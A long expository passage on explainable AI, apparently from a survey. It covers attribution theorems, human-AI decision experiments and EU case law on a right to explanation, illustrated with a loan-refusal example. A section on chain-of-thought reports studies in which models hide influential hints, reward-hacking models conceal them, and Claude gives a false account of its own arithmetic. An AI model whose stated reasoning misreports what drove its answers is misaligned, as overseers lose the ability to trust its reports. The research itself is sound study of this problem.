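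Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting a tie between features whose order keeps changing. This is sensible for a researcher who wants to know what generally predicts default, but less suitable for a refused applicant, because only one model refused him. If that model relied on his income, averaging its attributions with those of 24 others would hide this. Caraker and colleagues are independent researchers, and their work is a preprint. A computer has checked their proof, but this does not confirm their survey. Their result is also more about models that differ from one another than about explanations that misreport a model.

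### What an attribution cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that, for a single, fixed model, using feature attributions to infer how changing an input would change the prediction can be no better than guessing. For example, a positive attribution for income doesn't reliably show that more income would help, though many people read it that way.

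The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that is just a sum of separate curves, the contribution of each input depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem as proof that the two cannot coexist, which is wrong.)

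Comparing three models illustrates the idea of the proof. For each model, the applicant has an income of 2 and no debt, and the baseline is a person with no income or debt.

| Model | Score at income 0 | Score at income 2 | Contribution of income | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan network | 0 | 1 | +1 | Lowers the score |
| Score is half of income | 0 | 1 | +1 | Raises the score |
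| Loan network, altered only for very low incomes | 3 | 1 | −2 | Lowers the score |

Income has the same contribution in the top two models, even though they respond to more income in opposite ways. Its contribution differs between the loan network and the altered version, although the two behave identically near the applicant. These methods calculate a contribution that depends on the score at the baseline, which may be far from the applicant and irrelevant to his question.

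The theorem holds under four conditions. The input must vary over a continuous range, and the baseline must include cases outside the small range the question is about. The model must come from a family flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the applicant and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The person must draw her conclusion from the attribution alone, without other knowledge of the model or its training.

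Suppose an auditor applies a rule to attributions to detect models in which more income lowers the score. If the rule has at least an 80 per cent chance of flagging each such model, then for some models in which more income raises the score, the chance of a false flag is also at least 80 per cent. In the worst case, the rule is no better than flagging 80 per cent of all models at random.

This guarantee concerns the worst case, which networks trained on real data may not resemble. To test such networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten on each of eight datasets. They got the true answers by varying one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recording how the output changed. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the input mattered locally at all.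 On tabular data, LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better, presumably because they are based on the model's behaviour near the case being explained. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

The networks were small, and Shapley values do not measure local behaviour, although that is what many users want to know about.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model instead. For our applicant, the bank can enter incomes of 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, get scores of 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, and see that the score falls as income rises. They also calculate how many runs an auditor needs. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and she wants to catch any input that can move the output by 0.01 when that input varies over a range of 0.05. By their formula, each random try has a 40 per cent chance of revealing the effect, so five tries have a 92 per cent chance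 (1 − 0.6⁵). The method is reliable, but the number of runs grows quickly when inputs may act together. For ten such inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, she needs roughly 20,000 runs.

LIME and SHAP calculate their numbers from the model's own outputs, so Leonelli goes too far in concluding from their weaknesses that they have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output. The numbers do measure something narrower than people tend to think. Sarpong and Commey report a more serious problem, which is that people can deliberately manipulate attributions while hardly changing the predictions.

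### Reasoning in writing

Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer, in text that engineers call a chain of thought. A bank that gave loan files to such a model could read the model's stated reasons for recommending a refusal. But the model produces this text as it does any other, one word or part of a word at a time, and nothing in this process ensures that the text mentions everything that affected the answer.

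In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answer depended on the reasoning it wrote out. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and let the model finish. If the answer stays the same without half of the reasoning, the model did not need that half. The models often reached the correct answer despite these changes. The same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues, for instance by arranging all the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern.

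Newer models, called reasoning models, are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them by asking each model multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

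Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. When the hint presented the answer as information from unauthorised access to a computer system, which a supervisor would want to know about, Claude mentioned it 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hints was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training on difficult problems made Claude's reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one.

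The researchers also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases. In five of the six settings, the hint appeared in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. When James Chua and Owain Evans (2025) used similar hints, R1 described their influence 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the special training. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such studies, notes that their study used a single set of questions and only hints that appeal to somebody's opinion. It also cites a finding that faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning, so there may be no single figure for a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 date from early 2025, and the figures may not apply to the much more capable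 models their makers have released since.

Planted hints are also artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the problem in ordinary questions. If someone asks a model whether X is larger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is larger than X, the answers should differ. Some models answered yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time. At least one of these answers must be wrong, and if a model keeps doing this, it is probably justifying an answer it would have given anyway. Reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful.

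The best reason to trust written reasoning is that models sometimes need it. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to solve a long problem without writing out the intermediate steps, just as most people need paper for long division. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that when a task was hard enough to require written steps, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a program that read those steps. Written reasoning is therefore more informative about a long calculation than about a quick judgement, and recommending a refusal from a two-page loan file is probably closer to a quick judgement.

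Even reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer may omit an important factor. *Lie to Me* describes work that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect what affected the answer. If every step in a text is genuine but the text doesn't mention that an applicant's surname was decisive, a supervisor who reads it will not notice the discrimination.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a further objection from Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, that nearly all of these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. The tests can catch an unfaithful explanation, but confirming that an explanation is faithful requires examining the network itself.

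### Features and circuits

Looking at single units in a language model usually reveals little, because the same unit may be active for French text, legal terms and chemical formulas. Networks seem to represent concepts as patterns across many units, which researchers call features. Suppose a network has two units, and the pattern for Texas is (3, 1) and for "capital city" is (1, 4). If the units have the values (4, 5), the sum of the two patterns, both concepts are present, although neither unit represents either concept on its own.

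Nobody knows the patterns in advance, so researchers train another program to find them. It gets the values *h* of the units for many texts and learns a long list of patterns *d₁*, *d₂* and so on. For each text, it then chooses how strongly each pattern is present, *f₁*, *f₂* and so on, to minimise

$$\| h - (f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots) \|^2 + \lambda\,(|f_1| + |f_2| + \dots)$$

The squared term is the error in reproducing the values, and the other term penalises using many patterns at once. As in Rudin's formula for short rule lists, *λ* sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity. Researchers then name each pattern by looking at the texts for which it is strongest.

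In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a variant of this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their program learned 30 million features that stand in for part of the network's calculations. For a given prompt, it diagrams which features were active and how they affected one another. Researchers call a chain of features linked in this way a circuit.

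One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which together with features for capitals led to the answer, Austin. The diagram is only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by replacing the Texas features with features for California. The network then answered Sacramento, which is evidence that the Texas features had helped produce the original answer.

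### How the model added 36 and 59

The same study looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two small numbers without writing out any steps. To find out what a feature did, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and marked the sums for which the feature was active. Some features were active whenever the total fell in a certain range, and others only for particular last digits.

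For 36 + 59, the diagram showed two calculations side by side:

- One estimated the size of the result. It combined "about 36" and "about 60" into a total somewhere near 92.
- The other dealt only with the last digits. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and produced "ends in 5".

The model answered 95 because that is the closest number to its estimate of 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be off by several units without changing the answer, because the answer must end in 5. The diagram shows no step in which the model carried a 1.

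When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95. Children learn this method at school, and the model's training text contains many descriptions of it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating such descriptions, but had to learn separately how to add.

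The school method always gives the right total, so it matches the model's output on every sum the model gets right. That makes it a surrogate with excellent fidelity, but like the rule about the north of the city, it is a false account of how the model reached its answer. This doesn't matter to a pupil who wants to learn addition, but an engineer who used it to predict which sums the model will get wrong would look for errors in carrying and miss the ones that come from a poor estimate.

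One experiment shows that a model's reports about itself can sometimes depend on its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model's internal values and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At a well-chosen strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice one when he had inserted nothing. But it missed about four cases in five, and reports that unreliable are not much use to someone who needs to know why a model refused a loan.

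### How much of the model a circuit covers

The diagrams are a kind of surrogate, because they describe a program built from 30 million features rather than the original network. In a companion paper on the method, the group replaced parts of a smaller language model with the learned features. The best replacement predicted the same next word as the original only half the time. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers make up the difference with correction terms that nobody can interpret. The diagrams also don't explain how the network determines which earlier words to use at each point, which may be the most interesting part of the calculation.

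Rudin's objection to surrogates applies here too, but interventions answer part of it. If replacing the Texas features with California features makes the original network answer Sacramento, those features correspond to something the network uses, though how much else it uses remains uncertain.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, people needed hours to understand the diagram. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that features did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intentions in users' requests, and the team reduced its work on features.

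A bank could not spend hours on the diagram for every refusal, with only a modest chance of understanding it, but it can still check the reason that a language model writes. If the stated reason is a missed payment in March, staff can delete the record of the missed payment from a copy of the file and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, the bank knows that the missed payment alone did not decide the case. The missed payment may still have played a part, because there may have been other sufficient grounds.

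## Whether explanations help people decide and object

A bank can give an applicant a true explanation that he cannot use, so researchers have to find out whether explanations help by watching people use them.

### What people want from an explanation

The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed psychological studies of what people consider a good explanation. Burkart and Huber report his main findings:

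- People want a contrast. The applicant with an income of 2 asks why the bank refused him when it approved his neighbour, who earns half as much.
- They want a short answer that selects one or two causes. Related research adds that they prefer unusual causes to common ones.
- The answer has to suit the listener, including what he already knows and how he sees himself.
- People look for causes rather than statistics, and probabilities help them little.

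These findings describe what people like, which may differ from what helps them. People also prefer explanations that confirm their beliefs. A credit officer who distrusts young borrowers may be satisfied to read that the network refused an applicant for being 22, even if the network never used the applicant's age.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose testing explanations at three levels. The most demanding test gives people a real task, such as having credit officers decide on actual applications. A less demanding test gives volunteers a simplified task, such as guessing what the network will decide. The least demanding test involves no people and uses a proxy, such as the number of rules in a list. A proxy is acceptable only if studies with people have confirmed that it tracks what matters.

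Burkart and Huber complained that researchers published new explanation methods almost daily but ran few user studies and had no standard way to measure or compare explanations. There are many more experiments now, but they often measure different things under similar names. An explanation may lead a credit officer to feel that she understands the network, or to say that she trusts it. It may also help her rely on the network correctly, which means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, or it may improve her final decisions. Any one of these effects can occur without the others.

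### Feeling informed

The evidence is clearest that explanations make people feel better informed. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites experiments in which people who read explanations believed they understood them and became overconfident in their decisions, even when the explanations contained no useful information. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people were more confident that a language model's answers were right when its explanations were longer, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

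Explanations also tend to raise trust, though not by much. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. But more trust helps only if people trusted the system too little before. In a 2024 study by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues, more than 100 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with a program's help. When the program explained its diagnoses, the dermatologists trusted it more and felt surer of their own judgement, but they were no more accurate than when it gave only its diagnoses.

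### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a readable model rather than a post-hoc explanation. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments in New York with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same prediction. Some also saw the model's formula, while others saw only its output. The formula used either two of the facts or all eight. The version with two was:

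price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group who had no model. Those who saw the short formula were the best at anticipating the model's predictions. Those who saw the long formula were the worst, behind even people who saw no formula, so a fully open model can still confuse its readers.

Being able to predict the model did not make people use it better. The study had enough participants to detect a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model, but it found no significant difference between the short visible formula and the long hidden one. Participants said they were slightly more confident in the visible one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Measuring trust only with a questionnaire would therefore have suggested a benefit that did not appear in people's behaviour.

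People would have done best on ordinary apartments by copying the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists the average errors from this research as $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model, and $200,000 for the model alone.

To test whether people would notice a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula values it at $1,516,000 because it counts each bathroom at full price, however few people could live there. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who couldn't. The published statistics imply an average difference of about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation. Seeing the formula therefore made people slightly worse at correcting the mistake, and a second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as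 high, found the same effect.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned half the participants about the unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the formula did worse again when they got no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who were warned. The difference was also absent from the third experiment, in which people made their own estimates before they saw the model.

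This doesn't justify keeping the formula secret. The researchers used it to work out which apartment the model would misprice, which would have been much harder with a black box. An auditor with time to look for faults reads a formula differently from someone pricing twelve apartments for a flat fee of $2.50. The participants were also laypeople with little at stake, and every version of the model was linear.

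### Can a person and a program do better together?

Before 2020, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when a program explained its advice. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of these studies, the program alone did much better than the people alone, and better than the two together. In one study, people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the program's help, but the program alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. When the program is this much better, people can improve just by agreeing with it more often, so their improvement is not a reason to involve them in the decision.

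An explanation is useful to a person working with a program if it helps the person catch the program's mistakes. To test this, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the program were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the program's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions.

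The teams of people and the program did better than either alone in every condition. But explanations didn't help the teams significantly more than showing the program's confidence alone, even when human experts had written the explanations. This result qualifies Miller's finding about probabilities. The explanations also made people more likely to accept the program's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

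Explanations can change how much people rely on a network without changing how accurate their decisions are. Suppose a credit officer reviews 100 applications and the network is right about 80. Without explanations, she accepts 85 per cent of its correct recommendations and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. She gets 80 cases right, 68 by agreeing with the network and 12 by overruling it. With explanations, she accepts 90 per cent of the correct recommendations and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. She again gets 80 right, 72 by agreeing and 8 by overruling. Her employer would see that she follows the network more often and might conclude that the explanations work, even though her decisions are no more accurate.

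### Clinicians with a biased program

Medical staff might recognise bad explanations better than online volunteers because they have expert knowledge. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study. In an online survey, 457 American hospital clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. A program offered predictions for some patients, and half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

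The researchers had deliberately biased some of the predictions. One version of the program, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heat maps for these predictions highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians. Without help from a program, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73.0 per cent of the time.

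| Help from the program | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Normal predictions | +2.9 |
| Normal predictions with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to the biased predictions. Even that gain may be due to chance, because the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The clinicians worked on written cases and could not examine anyone, so they may be more alert on a ward. But this study gives hospitals little reason to rely on heat maps to protect patients from a faulty program.

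The form of the explanation makes some difference. In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians advice about chest X-rays. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the relevant area marked on the image were right about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for those who received a more general explanation of how the system decided. When the advice was wrong, only about a quarter in either group got the answer right.

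Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI, across many fields. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to this result. Because the average covers very different tasks and explanations, a particular explanation may still work well for some tasks. Miller himself cites a few experiments in which explanations did improve decisions, including one about picking mushrooms.

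### Explanations written by language models

Explanations can lead people to rely on wrong answers even when they are written in ordinary sentences rather than shown as highlighted words or heat maps. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answers, people relied more on both correct and incorrect ones. They relied less on incorrect answers if the model also gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. Sources help because readers can check them, and contradictions help because readers can notice them without knowing the subject.

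Conversation doesn't seem to prevent over-reliance either. Gaole He and colleagues (2025) compared a chat in which people could question a program about its predictions with a fixed display of explanations. People who used the chat understood the program better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. Over-reliance grew when a language model ran the conversation.

Training professionals to use AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues let 44 doctors trained in using AI choose whether to consult a language model's diagnostic advice. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in some cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The model's fluent reasoning did not enable the doctors who received errors to catch them all. But the trial did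 not vary the explanations, so it cannot show whether the reasoning made the errors more convincing.

### Evidence for and against several options

Miller blames these results partly on the usual arrangement, in which a program recommends one option and then gives reasons for it. People may focus on that option and stop looking for alternatives. He compares the program to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and points out the evidence for and against it. When Miller described the two to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

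He proposes building programs like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible conditions to three, without choosing between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back as evidence for it. It lists the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then look at the other conditions in the same way before she decides.

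For the loan applicant with an income of 2, such a tool would show the credit officer that unit *a* adds 4 to his score and unit *b* subtracts 3. She would then have to ask why unit *b* subtracts anything. If she saw only a recommendation to refuse the loan, she might never ask.

Miller supports the idea with research on how experts think. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A program that only defends its recommendation makes it harder to look for such evidence.

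Miller intends the method for important, infrequent decisions that allow enough time to explore and for which a person is accountable. A bank that decides on thousands of small loans a day could not use it for each one. He also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort. In experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, for instance, some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw a recommendation. This slightly reduced over-reliance, but overall performance did not improve significantly, and participants liked these versions least. The tool may also drop the correct diagnosis when it narrows the list, which would mislead a doctor as surely as a wrong recommendation.

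The first direct tests of the method are encouraging. In 2024, Thao Le, Miller and colleagues compared it with a recommendation plus an explanation, and with an explanation alone. People who saw evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions and relied less on the program when it was wrong, though they also ignored it slightly more often when it was right. The group that proposed the method ran these experiments, and trials with professionals at work would be much stronger evidence.

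Chenglei Si and colleagues ran a similar test on fact-checking, with 80 participants. People who read a language model's argument that a claim was true or false believed it too readily when it was wrong. This happened less often when they read arguments for both sides, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who used a search engine. A persuasive model can presumably produce a good argument for a false claim as well, and readers must still work out which side is right.

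### What the person judged can do with it

All these experiments tested people who use a program's advice. The refused applicant needs an explanation for a different purpose, to contest the decision or do better next time.

Many studies of people affected by a decision ask only for their opinions. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) described loan decisions to 267 people. Participants thought the process informed applicants better when it included explanations, and they thought the procedure was fairer when applicants could contest the decision. Greta Warren and colleagues (2022) also tested understanding, by asking 127 participants to predict a simple program's decisions after seeing different kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations helped them predict better than no explanation did, but no better than causal explanations. Participants still found the counterfactuals more satisfying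 and trustworthy. In another study that Burkart and Huber describe, people made more mistakes when asked how a changed input would affect the result than on other questions about the same system.

Language models can turn technical explanations into personal advice. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) had 114 university students judge how actionable such explanations were as mid-semester feedback. Their judgments don't show whether students would act on the advice or whether doing so would improve their grades.

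To find out whether explanations help people object, an institution would have to explain its decision to a random half of those it refuses, then count how many in each half find an error, appeal and win. Opinions about an imagined refusal cannot replace this test. The nearest large body of evidence concerns access to data rather than explanations. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission reported on 1,001 people who had checked their credit reports with a trained helper. About 26 per cent found at least one error that might matter. After the errors were disputed, 13 per cent of all participants had their credit score changed, and about 5 per cent moved into a better risk category. They needed access to their data, a helper and an agency that would correct the record, but they did not need to understand the scoring formula.

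Generic reasons do little to help people decide what to do next or object. Das and colleagues describe complaints about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian visa officers have used since 2018 to process applications faster. Immigration lawyers objected that officers used standard refusal templates, whose reasons seemed unconnected to the evidence applicants had sent. The immigration department replies that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions, but an applicant still can't tell from a standard paragraph whether the officer overlooked his bank statement. When applicants compare their cases online, they form what researchers call folk theories, informal ideas about how a system works that may well be wrong. Someone who acts on a wrong theory may correct something that had nothing to do with the refusal.

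### Advice that nobody could follow

A counterfactual may be impractical for the applicant, even though it seems to be what he needs, because the program that searches for it represents him only as a list of numbers. Unless someone adds this information, the program can't account for the fact that he can't become younger, that a past default stays on his record, or that a degree takes years to earn.

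Changing one input can also change another. Suppose the loan network gives a woman with an income of 1 and a debt of 0.5 a score of −0.5 and rejects her application. The bank tells her, correctly, that it would have approved the loan if her debt had been 0.1. She takes a second job that pays 0.4, uses the money to reduce her debt to 0.1 and applies again while she still has the job. Her income is now 1.4, which gives *a* = 1.3, *b* = 0.5 and a score of 2.6 − 1.5 = 1.1. The network rejects her again. The counterfactual was true only if her income stayed the same, and she had no way to reduce her debt without earning more.

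The simplest remedy is to mark inputs such as age as fixed and to let others change in only one direction. Burkart and Huber also mention a method called FACE, which looks for a path to approval through combinations of inputs that are common among real cases. This avoids bizarre suggestions, but she may still be unable to follow a path that other customers could take. Other methods use a causal model, a description of how one change brings about others. If the model included the fact that she can only repay the debt by earning more, the program would reject the advice in our example. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues argued in 2021 that good advice requires this kind of knowledge, because people perform actions rather than set inputs one by one. But someone has to supply the causal model, and for income, debt and employment it will often be uncertain. The bank may also retrain its network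 before she returns, so it should say how long its advice will hold.

An applicant may benefit from knowing about a change he can't make. "We would have approved you if you had been ten years younger" is useless as advice, but it could be his best evidence for a complaint. If the bank excludes age from the search to keep its advice practical, he will never see this. The bank should therefore run a separate search that varies only the inputs he can't change, and tell him if changing any of them would have reversed the decision.

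## What the law accepts as an explanation

Where the bank lends determines whether it has to tell a refused applicant anything about his income, debt or age. In the European Union, he can demand an explanation if a computer alone made the decision. In the United States, he is entitled to the main reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a computer made it. Neither rule requires the bank to use a model that people can read. It can keep a neural network and explain the results separately, as long as the explanation accurately describes the network.

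### Two articles and a recital

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

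Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision; neither article does. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and give the lawmakers' reasons. Recital 71 lists several safeguards, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. Burkart and Huber follow this reading in their survey.

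Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. Lawmakers had considered requiring an explanation in the binding text but left it out, which suggests they did not want to make it compulsory. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words as two articles about what companies must tell people when collecting their data. At that point there is no decision to explain, so Wachter and her colleagues concluded that the words could only mean a general description of the system.

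Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered the same year that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. A general description would rarely be enough. The argument remained open until the EU's highest court took it up, and *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) still describes the right to an explanation as implicit.

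### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who must give the explanation. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

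If that argument had succeeded, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would have owed her none because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained a score that SCHUFA had calculated. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

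If a bank's credit officer nearly always accepts the network's result, a loan applicant can cite the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the network made the decision, although that case involved two separate companies. If the officer examines each file and often overrules the network, the decision probably falls outside Article 22, and the applicant may lose his right to an explanation under the GDPR.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

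In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU turned to the content of the explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

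CK had received only a score and a statement that the agency had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. The score indicated very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand. In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the law. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had given her nothing new since the judgment.

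A court in Vienna then had to decide what the agency had to tell CK, and appointed an expert. The expert said the agency should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

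The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of its result, because they cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.

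The CJEU said that the Vienna court could, for example, accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. In the English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the company used them. The press release is not binding, but the addition fits the requirement to explain the procedure.

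The ruling favours Goodman and Flaxman on the main point, though the right comes from Article 15 and the recital only supports it. The right is also narrower than the phrase "right to explanation" might suggest. People have to ask for the explanation, they can get one only for decisions covered by Article 22, and they have no general right to see the algorithm.

The CJEU rejected the broadest form of the agency's claim to secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data has to hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. The ruling puts into practice Cofone and Strandburg's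 view that companies should not judge their own claims to secrecy.

### A letter to the refused applicant

If the bank sent the man with an income of 2 the loan network's six weights and its cut-off, he could calculate his score by hand, but under the Austrian ruling the bank would not have explained the decision. The bank would do better to write, "We used your income and your debt. With no debt and an income of 1.5, you would have got the loan."

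This letter probably meets the standard, because it identifies the data and shows how a change would have altered the result. A strict court might also ask for the principle behind the decision. For the loan network, the bank could add that it approves people without debt if their income is between 0.75 and 1.5. If the network had a million weights, the bank probably could not state such a rule and would have to argue that the counterfactual is enough.

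The bank could not explain a different model in place of the one it used. According to the Vienna court, the assessment that led the operator to refuse CK did not match the one the agency had shown her. The CJEU said that, if so, the agency had to explain the difference and how it had reached the result the operator used. A surrogate such as the rule "approve people from the north" would face the same difficulty, because the network did not apply that principle.

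### Consumer credit and high-risk AI

Two newer EU laws contain their own rights to an explanation:

| Law | When the right applies | What the person can get | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision has a significant effect | Meaningful information about the logic | In force |
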